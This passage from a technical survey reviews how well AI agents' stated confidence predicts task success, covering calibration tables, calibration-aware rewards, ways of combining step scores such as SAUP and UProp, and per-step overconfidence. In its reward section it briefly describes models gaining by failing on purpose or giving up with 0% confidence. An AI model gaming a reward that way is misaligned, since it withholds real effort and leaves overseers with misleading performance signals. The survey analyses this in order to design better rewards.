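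These mistakes also affected the models' forecasts. A false report of progress tended to raise a model's confidence in its forecast of the outcome, but by less than a true report did.

After each run, the model listed the requirements it had met and gave the probability that its list was exactly right. The table shows how good those probabilities were, before and after Yang and colleagues corrected them with a curve fitted on other tasks:

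*c*′ = σ(*a* × logit(*c*) + *b*)

Here *c* is the stated confidence, logit(*c*) is log[*c*/(1 − *c*)], and *a* and *b* are fitted with the constraint *a* ≥ 0.

| Model | ECE as stated | ECE after correction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.270 | 0.092 | 0.806 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.137 | 0.111 | 0.865 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.190 | 0.120 | 0.817 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.835 |
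| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.130 | 0.086 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.331 | 0.096 | 0.689 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.354 | 0.139 | 0.816 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.221 | 0.125 | 0.738 |

The AUROCs are much higher than those for programming agents, but they measure something easier, because a model that confidently reports its own failure has made a correct report. The tasks also range from waving a hand to long combinations of chores, so a model can rank many pairs correctly just by giving lower confidence on the chores.

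A confidence signal can be useless even when its calibration error is low after correction, as with Llama's forecasts of its success at household tasks. When Gemini judged whether its latest step had made progress, its corrected calibration error was only 0.0003, but its AUROC within a run was 0.50, no better than chance.

### Where stated confidence is useful

Stated confidence needs no access to a model's internals and costs almost nothing when the agent writes a number beside its answer. It costs more when the reviewer has to explore the code first, as in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, but even $0.52 is a small price if a person would otherwise check every patch. Bouchard and Chauhan found self-assessment the best of the inexpensive methods in most of their settings, though they also counted a score based on token probabilities as self-assessment.

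An agent's stated confidence can also provide information that nobody else has. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each one a probability before it tried to solve the 87 that remained after an audit. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.714. Because the problems were unsolved, the model could not simply recall which ones had known answers. It had also left out problems it considered hopeless, which probably made the remaining ones harder to rank.

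### Training models to state honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence it states. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT introduced a reward that also depends on the stated confidence, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR):

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

Here *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has a true probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

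*p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

which is highest when *c* = *p*. An honest model then earns *p*², so it still gains by being right more often.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty is the Brier score rather than the logarithmic score, although both reward honesty. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would earn 0, so the model would do better to fail on purpose. With the Brier penalty, the honest answer earns 0.25 on average, while the deliberately wrong one still earns 0.

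The incentive to try is still weak on hard questions. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.2 adds 0.2 to the ordinary reward but only 0.04 to the RLCR reward. A right answer with a stated confidence of 0% also earns no more than a wrong one. When Xuan and colleagues used this reward to train search agents, accuracy fell in most cases. They therefore designed a second reward that always favours right answers:

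*R* = 1 + *β*₁[1 − (1 − *c*)²] if the answer is right, and −*β*₂*c*² if it is wrong

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. The reward is highest for an honest *c* only if *β*₁ and *β*₂ are equal. The table gives results on HotpotQA.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | ordinary | 27.4% | 0.699 | 0.599 |
| | RLCR | 24.3% | 0.148 | 0.902 |
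| | separated | 29.2% | 0.286 | 0.688 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 54.8% | 0.424 | 0.551 |
| | RLCR | 48.7% | 0.330 | 0.583 |
| | separated | 56.8% | 0.326 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-4B | ordinary | 46.6% | 0.408 | 0.671 |
| | RLCR | 36.6% | 0.184 | 0.856 |
| | separated | 45.9% | 0.269 | 0.740 |

RLCR's highest AUROCs are misleading, because an agent that gives up on a question and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated on it, and its answer is easy to rank. On Natural Questions, RLCR cut the smallest model's accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. That model's calibration error and Brier score were both 0.091, as happens when a model states only 0% or 100%. The separated reward kept accuracy close to the ordinary level or above it, so its improvement in ranking is more convincing. But its calibration error was still near 0.3, so the stated numbers are far from real probabilities. A mathematics agent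 trained the same way still had a calibration error above 0.5 on competition problems.

One reason stated confidence is hard to trust is that the values cluster around a few numbers that models give for both right and wrong answers, even after calibration training (*Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, 2026). *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that, in this kind of training, a model learns only from the values it happens to write. A model that almost always states 95% will rarely state 40%, so it gets little feedback showing that 40% would have earned a higher reward.

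With agents, one must also decide what the confidence should predict. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step the chance that the whole task would succeed, and rewarded each statement according to the final outcome. In the household simulator ALFWorld, four versions of the reward reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing the success rate. Much of this improvement came from learning how rarely the agent succeeds. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, so always stating a confidence of 0.057 would give a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better). The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

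Training also made stated confidence better at ranking successful runs above failed ones. Over the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of these early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% belonged to successful runs, compared with 49% before training and 20% of early steps overall. In one test, the untrained model stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks, whereas the trained agents' first estimates varied from task to task.

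Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes any advantage from recognising hard tasks. In this comparison, training brought no detectable improvement on ALFWorld. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, it raised within-task AUROC by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when the comparison covered the full run.

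## Can scores for single steps be combined into one for the whole task?

Combining step scores into a reliable score for the whole task requires knowing how success at one step affects success at the next. The simplest rule multiplies the chances that each step succeeds. Under this rule, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing a 50-step task. At 95% per step, the chance would be about 8%. To have a 90% chance of completing the task, the agent would have to get each step right 99.8% of the time.

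This calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently and that one failed step ruins the task. Most agents violate both assumptions.

### Two steps and a coin

Lin and colleagues use an example to show that even perfectly calibrated step scores are not enough to score the whole task. An agent takes two steps, and the task succeeds only if both do. A single toss of a fair coin determines how both steps turn out. Each step succeeds half the time, so a scorer that gives each one 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. But the product of the two scores, 0.25, is not the task's chance of success, because the steps are not independent.

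Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and a single coin flip decides the outcome of both. If both steps succeed on heads, the agent completes the task in half of all runs. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent never completes it. The step scores are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only those scores can distinguish the two agents.

For two steps with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the missing information is the correlation *ρ* between their outcomes:

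Pr(both succeed) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With the coin, this is 0.25 + 0.25*ρ*, which gives 0.5 when *ρ* is 1 and 0 when *ρ* is −1. The possible error is smaller when both steps are reliable. If each succeeds 90% of the time, the true chance that both succeed is between 0.80 and 0.90, and the product is 0.81.

The range of possible task success rates widens with more steps. If a task requires fifty steps that each succeed 98% of the time, its success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 98%. It is 98% if all the steps fail in the same 2% of runs, and 0 if every run contains exactly one failed step, which is possible because 50 × 2% = 100%.

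### The exact rule

Multiplication does work with a different set of probabilities. Let *q*ₜ be the chance that step *t* succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. The chance *R* that every step succeeds is then exactly

*R* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*_T

In the coin example, *q*₁ is 0.5 and *q*₂ is either 1 or 0, which gives the right answer both times.

Suppose an airline's agent opens the right reservation in 90 of 100 runs and picks the right flight in 90. If it picks the right flight in 88 of the 90 runs where it opened the right reservation, *q*₂ is 88/90, or 0.978. Both steps succeed in 88% of runs, but multiplying the two overall rates gives 81%.

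Lin and colleagues also derive how far *q* can differ from the overall success rate *p* at step *k*:

*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ = *ρ*ₖ √(*p*ₖ(1 − *p*ₖ)) √((1 − *R*ₖ₋₁)/*R*ₖ₋₁)

Here *R*ₖ₋₁ is the chance that a run reaches step *k* without a failure (a "clean" run), and *ρ*ₖ is the correlation between reaching step *k* clean and succeeding at it. The last factor grows as clean runs become rarer. Suppose a step has a success rate of 98% and a weak correlation of 0.1. If 90% of runs are still clean, *q* is 0.985. If only 40% are, *q* is 0.997, so the failure rate among clean runs is 0.3%, compared with 2% for the step overall.

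The sum of the absolute values of these gaps is an upper limit on the error of the simple product. This limit is useful mainly for short tasks. In a representative 20-step case, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13, so it no longer constrains the error.

*q* is hard to estimate for late steps because few runs get that far without a failure. If a developer starts with 300 labelled runs and 5% of the remaining clean runs fail at each step, only about 24 reach step 50 without a failure. With 300 labelled runs, the developer may do better to fit a score directly to whole runs, as Holistic Trajectory Calibration does.

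Multiplying the confidence an agent reports for each step adds another source of error. If an agent states 0.99 for independent steps that succeed 95% of the time, the product over 20 steps is 0.82, but the true chance is 0.36. Positive dependence between steps, which Lin and colleagues measured in a household simulator, instead makes the product of the true rates too low. A product far above the real success rate therefore suggests that the step scores are inflated. The two errors can cancel out, so a product that matches the success rate on one set of tasks may be badly wrong on another.

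### When the agent can try again

All these formulas treat the task as a success if and only if every step succeeds. But an agent that misspells a name in a search, gets no result and searches again has failed at one step and may still complete the task. Multiplying the step scores, including the one for the failed search, then gives a score for the task that is too low.

Multiplying the success rates of single steps can greatly underestimate an agent's chance of completing a task if the agent repairs its own errors. Suppose 2% of steps fail independently, but the agent notices and repairs three-quarters of the failures. Only 0.5% of steps then fail permanently, so the chance of completing 50 steps is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%, rather than 36%. Multiplying can also overestimate the chance of success, because an agent may carry out every step correctly but leave out one that the task required.

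A tester can avoid the assumption by comparing a forecast for the whole task directly with the task's outcome. The forecasts have to be calibrated separately at each step, because otherwise forecasts that are too low early on could hide ones that are too high later.

### What counts as a successful step?

Whether multiplying step scores gives a correct score for the whole task also depends on how the tester labels the steps. In most research, testers label a step by whether it met its local goal, such as finding the right page in a search. They could instead label it by whether the task can still succeed after the step.

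The two labels can differ. A failed search misses its local goal, but the agent can still complete the task. A booking call may go through as intended and still make the task impossible, if the ticket is for the wrong day and the airline doesn't allow changes.

With the second kind of label, the task succeeds exactly when every step does, even if the agent retries. This label also fixes the coin example in which the agent never succeeds. There, the first step achieves its local goal on heads, but the second step is then certain to fail. The first step therefore never leaves the task winnable, so its calibrated score is 0 rather than 0.5.

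The drawback is that this label is usually unobservable during a run. To know whether the task is still winnable, the scorer would have to solve much of the problem that the combined score was meant to solve. Rerunning the agent from the same point measures how likely it is to succeed, not just whether success is possible. This difference matters when an agent takes useless steps until it reaches its step limit. The task may remain winnable almost to the end, so the label would count nearly all of those steps as successes.

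### Adding up uncertainty

Oh and colleagues define uncertainty for the trajectory as a whole and then split it into parts. With *A* for actions, *O* for observations and *E* for the state of the environment, their formula is

*U*(trajectory) = *U*(*E*₀, *O*₀) + Σ [*U*(*A*ᵢ | *E*ᵢ₋₁, *O*ᵢ₋₁) + *U*(*O*ᵢ | *A*ᵢ, *E*ᵢ)]

The first term covers the task and the user's opening request. The terms in brackets cover the agent's choice of action and what the tool or user returns.

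If *U* is the negative logarithm of a probability, this sum is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The product is exact even when steps depend on one another, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. However, each is the probability that the agent takes an action, not that the action is right. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, its choice adds log 2 (about 0.69) to the total even if both actions are good.

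The observation term is hard to estimate because a scorer has no access to the probabilities behind a customer's reply. On τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues used the agent's model to estimate how predictable the simulated customer's messages were. Its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages.

Most methods therefore keep only the action terms and combine them with a simple rule. The table shows the results of four such rules for a run with invented confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.99, and for the same run with ten routine steps inserted before the last one.

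| Rule | Five steps | With ten more steps at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Last step | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Averaging the step scores hides a single doubtful step, especially in a long run. Taking the lowest score catches that step but gives the same result whether there is one such step or five. Using only the last step's score misses any doubt that doesn't persist to the end. In their comparison, Bouchard and Chauhan also found that the best rule varies with the model and the task.

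None of the four rules accounts for what an action achieves. If the agent is unsure which flight the customer wants and asks, the answer may resolve the uncertainty, but the earlier low score still counts in the product, the mean and the minimum. Oh and colleagues argue that a better method would reduce uncertainty when the agent obtains information. In their telecom runs, average action uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones.

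### SAUP: giving more weight to steps that go astray

An early attempt at a better rule, first described in *SAUP* (2024), gives more weight to steps where the agent seems to be losing track of the question. The version published in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) has four stages for a ReAct agent.

1. Compute each step's uncertainty *U*ᵢ from the token probabilities of the thought and the action, adjusted for length.
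2. Measure two distances with a small language model. "Inquiry drift" is the distance between the original question and the trajectory so far. The "inference gap" is the distance between what the agent thought or did at a step and what it observed.
3. Convert the distances into a weight *W*ᵢ. The simple version adds them. The learned version uses a hidden Markov model, which infers from the sequence of distances whether the agent is on track, moderately off track or far off track.
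4. Combine the weighted values as a root mean square, which emphasises large ones:

*U*(agent) = √[(1/*N*) Σ (*W*ᵢ*U*ᵢ)²]

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find out whether coffee helps with weight loss. It moves on to appetite suppression and then to whether weight-loss programmes recommend coffee, and wrongly concludes that coffee is an effective way to lose weight. Its uncertainty is low at every step, so a plain average of the step scores would not flag the error.

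Suppose each of three steps has an uncertainty of 0.1. If the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the combined uncertainty, calculated as the root mean square of the weighted values, is 0.027. If the agent drifts at the last step and that weight rises to 1.5, the combined uncertainty is 0.089, more than three times as high.

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on question answering with models from 2024. The table shows AUROC on two of their three datasets.

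| Dataset and model | Best single-step method | Unweighted root mean square | SAUP, distances only | SAUP, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.762 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.726 | 0.755 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.809 | 0.783 |
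| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.806 | 0.809 |

The distances helped a great deal on StrategyQA, and most of that gain did not require the learned version, which needs manually labelled runs. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, neither version beat the unweighted rule, and giving later steps more weight did best, at 0.797.

Part of the gain may come from the length of the runs. A run probably drifts further from the question as it gets longer, and longer runs tend to fail more often. Zhao and colleagues did not include run length among the methods they compared. They also used only 229 questions from StrategyQA.

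### A later test on customer service

Bouchard and Chauhan adapted SAUP to their τ²-bench runs and tried five versions. Each version's average AUROC over 15 combinations of model and domain was between 0.426 and 0.434, which is worse than guessing. The best simple rule, which used the sequence probability of the last turn, scored 0.53.

The weights made almost no difference. The version with equal weights averaged 0.426, and the hidden Markov version scored higher in only 7 of the 15 combinations. The low scores therefore probably come from the token probabilities of actions, which were a poor guide to success on these tasks. On BFCL, where token probabilities worked better, the hidden Markov version scored above 0.5 for four of the five models. Bouchard and Chauhan did not test the cause.

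Their versions also differed from SAUP in ways that could have weakened the method. Bouchard and Chauhan scored only the tokens of each action, because the runs had no clearly separate thoughts, and they had no labels for whether the agent was on track. They also rescaled the weights within each run so that long runs would not automatically look worse. But rescaling also removes some of what SAUP is meant to detect, because a run that drifts throughout no longer gets larger weights than one that stays on track. In the three-step example, rescaling cuts the ratio between the two totals from 3.3 to 1.3. They therefore say that their results are not evidence for or against the original method.

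### UProp: inheriting uncertainty from earlier decisions

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, ask how much of a step's uncertainty comes from earlier decisions. They split the uncertainty of decision *y*ₜ into two parts:

*H*(*y*ₜ) = *H*(*y*ₜ | earlier decisions) + *I*(*y*ₜ; earlier decisions)

The first part, intrinsic uncertainty, is how much the decision still varies once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second, extrinsic uncertainty, is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, which measures how much knowing them would help predict it.

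Suppose an agent is equally likely to book flight 332 or 338, and then always reserves a seat on the flight it booked. Given the booking, the seat call is certain, so its intrinsic uncertainty is zero, and a scorer that looked only at the seat call in its context would find no uncertainty. Before the booking is known, the seat call could be for either flight, so its extrinsic uncertainty is log 2, or about 0.69.

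To estimate both parts, UProp samples ten possible decisions at each step, carries out one chosen at random, and continues until the task ends. It repeats the whole process ten times. The spread of the samples' token probabilities gives the intrinsic part. Measuring the mutual information properly would mean continuing from many alternatives at every step, so UProp uses an approximation:

extrinsic part from one earlier step ≈ −log Σ *K*(*d*ₙ)

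Here *d*ₙ is the distance in wording between sample *n* at the earlier step and the decision the agent carried out, and *K* shrinks as *d*ₙ grows. UProp adds the two parts over all steps, adjusts for run length, and averages over the runs that end in the answer it is scoring.

With this approximation, the probability of the current decision cancels out of the derivation, so the extrinsic part depends only on how varied the earlier samples were. If an agent words its greeting in ten different ways and then always makes the same lookup, UProp assigns the lookup some inherited uncertainty, even though the greeting had no effect on the lookup.

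Duan and colleagues state that the total converges to the entropy of the whole trajectory, but by the chain rule that entropy is the sum of the intrinsic parts alone. The flight example has only one real choice, with an entropy of 0.69. Adding both parts at both steps gives 1.39, because the same choice is counted again when the agent reserves the seat. Counting an early doubtful choice repeatedly may still produce a useful warning, so the score should be judged by whether it predicts failure.

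UProp did slightly better than the alternatives when Duan and colleagues tested it with five models, including GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, on Linux tasks from AgentBench and on StrategyQA. Its average AUROC on the Linux tasks was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for predictive entropy averaged over the steps. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Predictive entropy did better for one model on each benchmark.

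When the researchers removed the extrinsic part, the average on the Linux tasks fell to 0.718. The drop makes the extrinsic part look more valuable than it is, because the version without it did worse than ordinary predictive entropy.

For a five-step task, UProp's default settings require about 500 sampled decisions and ten complete runs. The method also assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same observations, so it doesn't account for tools that return different results on different days.

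## Does an agent's confidence become more accurate as a task proceeds?

An agent's forecasts of success do not always improve as it works, even though it gathers more evidence. In experiments by Lin and colleagues, all four models tested became more overconfident late in their runs. Results on other tasks are mixed. In some studies, forecasts became more accurate towards the end but were usually still too high.

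### Measuring calibration at each step

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. Each forecast is a checkpoint, and its label is the eventual outcome of the run. Their trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) is ordinary ECE applied to the checkpoints of all runs together. The tester groups forecasts of similar size and computes

TC-ECE = Σ (checkpoints in group / all checkpoints) × |success rate of group − mean forecast of group|

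The signed gap treats each step separately and keeps the direction of the error:

*g*(*t*) = mean forecast at step *t* − success rate of the runs that reach step *t*

A positive gap means overconfidence. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks and always forecasts a 60% chance of success, and the tester checks it at steps 1 and 5.

| Checkpoints | Number | Mean forecast | Successes | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
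| Step 1 | 20 | 0.60 | 14 (70%) | −0.10 |
| Step 5 | 10 | 0.60 | 4 (40%) | +0.20 |
| Both together | 30 | 0.60 | 18 (60%) | 0 |

TC-ECE is zero even though the forecasts are too low at step 1 and too high at step 5. The agent never changed its forecast, but the success rate fell because the ten runs that ended before step 5 all succeeded, leaving the harder cases. The signed gap has a similar weakness within a step, because forecasts that are too high for some runs can offset forecasts that are too low for others. A tester therefore needs both measures.

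### Short runs on HotpotQA

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 HotpotQA questions by looking up article titles, with a limit of six steps. It answered 65.7% correctly, and the TC-ECE of its forecasts was 0.125. The last row of the table shows the gap after isotonic regression, fitted to all steps together.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
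| Runs reaching the step | 300 | 299 | 256 | 55 | 29 | 15 |
| Average forecast | 49.0% | 63.4% | 84.2% | 62.4% | 55.9% | 45.3% |
| Share that succeeded | 65.7% | 65.9% | 68.0% | 34.5% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Signed gap | −0.166 | −0.025 | +0.163 | +0.278 | +0.283 | +0.320 |
| Gap after correction | −0.072 | −0.027 | +0.014 | +0.263 | +0.316 | +0.414 |

Across all 954 checkpoints, the mean forecast was only about 0.013 above the mean success rate, because the early and late errors nearly cancel.

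Up to step 3, the gap grew because the forecasts rose steeply while the success rate barely changed. After step 3, the forecasts fell, but the success rate fell further because two-thirds of the runs had ended at step 3 and most of those were correct. At step 6 the agent was slightly less confident than at step 1, but it was overconfident because it hadn't lowered its forecast enough for a run that had gone on so long.

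The gap rose from −0.096 over steps 1 and 2 to +0.286 over steps 4 to 6. Few runs got past step 3, but the later gap was larger in all 5,000 resamples of the runs.

The correction reduced TC-ECE to just 0.028, but it barely narrowed the gap at step 4 and widened the gaps at steps 5 and 6. A single curve adjusts a forecast of 0.6 the same way at step 1 and step 5. Fitting a separate curve for each step would avoid this, but 15 runs are too few to fit one for step 6.

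Reporting the worst ECE for any single step doesn't reliably reveal the drift either. For the uncorrected forecasts, the worst value was 0.289, 2.3 times the pooled ECE. But small samples inflate ECE, and in simulations even a scorer that was perfectly calibrated at every step had a median ratio of 2.2. Lin and colleagues also had to exclude steps 5 and 6 from this calculation because each had fewer than 30 checkpoints. The signed gap needs much less data, so they recommend reporting it for steps with few checkpoints too, along with the number of runs.

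The researchers also ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same questions with the same prompts. It answered 71.7% correctly, but its TC-ECE was 0.248, about twice Qwen's. Gemini was overconfident at every step, with a gap of +0.245 early and +0.608 late, so using a newer and more accurate model did not remove the problem. The size of the late gap is very uncertain because Gemini's runs averaged only 2.7 steps, which left 13 late checkpoints and a 95% interval from +0.333 to +0.843.

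### Household tasks with up to 50 steps

Runs in ALFWorld were much longer. Qwen3.5-9B made 512 attempts at 134 simulated household tasks, and Llama-3.1-8B made 416 at the same tasks. The agents also stated their confidence in each action. Runs were limited to 50 steps, and the table compares steps 1–10 with steps 41–50.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51.4% | 31.7% |
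| Average number of steps | 33.5 | 38.3 |
| Gap in forecasts of task success, early | −0.117 | +0.301 |
| Gap in forecasts of task success, late | +0.420 | +0.832 |
| Gap in confidence in single actions, early | −0.225 | −0.107 |
| Gap in confidence in single actions, late | −0.311 | −0.133 |

Late in the task, the gap between Llama's forecasts and its actual success rate is close to the largest possible. Its forecasts must have averaged at least 83%, while at most 17% of the runs succeeded.

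Confidence in single actions was too low throughout, so a tester can't infer the calibration of one kind of confidence from the other. The lenient step labels may explain part of this underconfidence, because even a useless action could count as correct.

Agents were confident when they made their first mistake. Qwen made it about a third of the way through the run and Llama about a fifth, and both stated a confidence of about 85% in the action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to a position at least as close to the goal as before the mistake. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs with a mistake succeeded, and 8% of Llama's. The published figures imply success rates of about 78% and 71% for runs without one. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing the damage. That is plausible, but harder tasks could also produce both more mistakes and more failures.

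Lin and colleagues ran Gemini only on HotpotQA, so their evidence on long runs comes from two small open models in one simulator. The gap between a model's early confidence and its actual success rate can also change from one task to another. Qwen3.5-9B was underconfident at the start of ALFWorld runs, but *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that it overestimated its success rate by 38 to 41 percentage points before starting command-line tasks. A larger model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its rate by 13 to 15 points.

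### Can forecasts beat a count of the steps?

A useful forecast should contain more information than the number of steps taken so far. Lin and colleagues therefore fitted a simple statistical model that predicts success from that number alone. The table also includes the running product of the agent's confidence in its individual actions.

| Agent and task | Score | TC-ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
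| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Forecast | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Forecast | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Forecast | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Product of step confidences | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
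| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number did better than the forecasts on all three measures for both models, and the differences remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The HotpotQA results for Qwen are less certain. Its forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step number did but had a worse Brier score. With twelve comparisons on these data, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46% if the tests were independent and there were no real differences. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither difference was significant, though the product of step confidences still ranked runs better than the step number. Gemini's forecasts ranked runs clearly better than the step number, whose AUROC was only 0.495 on such short runs, but the forecasts' TC-ECE was more than 0.2 higher.

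The step number predicts success well on ALFWorld because easy tasks end early. Runs on the easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and 97% succeeded, while runs on the hardest type averaged 46 steps and 13.5% succeeded. This raises the pooled AUROC considerably, because many of its pairs compare an early step of a successful run with a late step of a failed one. But if two runs are both at step 10, the step number doesn't show which is more likely to succeed.

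Hathidara measured this limit in a separate ALFWorld experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Over whole runs, a score based only on each step's position had a higher AUROC than the untrained agent's stated confidence, and matched or beat the stated confidence of every trained version. Over the first three steps, the position score's AUROC fell to 0.50, while the untrained agent's stated confidence reached 0.69. Stated confidence can therefore add information early in a run, when there is most time to act on a warning.

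That early information can disappear from a pooled result. In recorded runs from ALFWorld, the text game TextWorld and the shopping simulator WebShop, Hathidara removed whatever the step number and the length of the agent's output could predict. The untrained agent's confidence then had AUROCs of 0.534, 0.479 and 0.509, respectively, compared with 0.626, 0.677 and 0.811 after training on the outcomes of whole runs.

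The same pooling complicates Llama's AUROC of 0.293. Its forecasts rose from roughly 0.6 in the first ten steps to at least 0.83 in the last ten, while successful runs were dropping out of the pool. That alone would push the pooled AUROC below 0.5, even if the forecasts ranked runs at chance level within each step. A monitor that applied one threshold at every step would still produce misleading results.

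### Why the baseline must not use the final length

A run's final length is unavailable to a live monitor, so a baseline that uses it has an unfair advantage, as the earlier HotpotQA comparison showed. On ALFWorld, the final length is almost enough to predict the result, because successful runs tend to stop when the task is done and failed ones tend to continue to the limit. When Lin and colleagues added the final length to the baseline, Llama's AUROC rose by an average of 0.217, to nearly 1, which would leave almost any forecast little room to improve on it.

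Testers can also distort results by leaving out unfinished runs. *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* reports that scoring only completed WebShop runs excluded 47% of the sample. The excluded runs were about three times as long as the completed ones, and accounting for them changed the reported score.

### Why recalibration cannot repair the ranking

Isotonic regression can't fix a bad ranking because it never reverses the order of two forecasts. For Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, it cut TC-ECE from 0.209 to 0.008 but raised AUROC only from 0.533 to 0.549. For Llama, whose forecasts were mostly ranked backwards, it produced the constant forecast described earlier.

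Reversing Llama's forecasts would raise their AUROC to 0.707, still below the 0.768 from using the step number as the predictor. The same reversal would make Qwen's forecasts worse than chance.

On HotpotQA, fitting the correction to 25 labelled runs improved calibration in about three-quarters of resamples, and fitting it to 200 almost always did. Using more labels did not improve the ranking, which was no better than that of the original forecasts at any sample size.

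### How strongly do steps depend on one another?

Multiplying step success rates gives the chance of a run without a failed step only if the steps are independent. ALFWorld's planner made it possible to compare this product with real runs. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product for the first 20 steps was 49.0%, but 62.2% of runs had no failed step by then. By step 50, the product was 13.9%, but 27.4% of runs still had no failed step. These figures don't measure task completion.

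The product was too low because failed steps cluster in the same runs. Some of this clustering occurs because a hard task causes errors in every attempt. The researchers removed the effect of difficulty by comparing repeated attempts at the same task. They then used three definitions of success to measure the correlation between having no failed steps so far and succeeding at the next step.

| A step succeeds if | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
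|---|---|---|
| it does not move the agent further from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| the simulator allows the action | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| it moves the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

All the correlations are clearly above zero except the two in the first row, where Qwen's is barely above zero and Llama's could be zero. The definition in that row, which was also used for the product of 0.490, is so lenient that steps rarely fail, so there are few failures to measure. Without the adjustment for difficulty, Qwen's correlation in that row was 0.079, so differences between tasks probably explain much of the gap between 0.490 and 0.622. The stricter definitions give better evidence that one error makes another more likely within a run.

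When an agent multiplies its stated confidence in each step to estimate its chance of getting every step right, dependence between the steps matters much less than overconfidence. Lin and colleagues showed this by giving Qwen2.5-32B chains of four unrelated questions from GSM8K (school mathematics) or TriviaQA (trivia). The model answered each chain either in one conversation or in separate ones. Depending on the condition, it answered 73% to 79% of the questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 90% to 98%. Multiplying its confidences gave a predicted rate of 65% to 91% for getting all four questions right, but the actual rate was 29% to 42%.

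Errors were measurably correlated only for mathematics questions in a shared conversation, with a correlation of 0.089. In that condition, the product of the step confidences predicted 84% success, but the true rate was 42%. Overconfidence added 0.468 to the prediction error, and dependence between steps reduced it by 0.048. The correlation was one of four tested without correcting for multiple comparisons, so it is weak evidence that sharing a conversation causes errors to cluster.

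### Do forecasts improve on other tasks?

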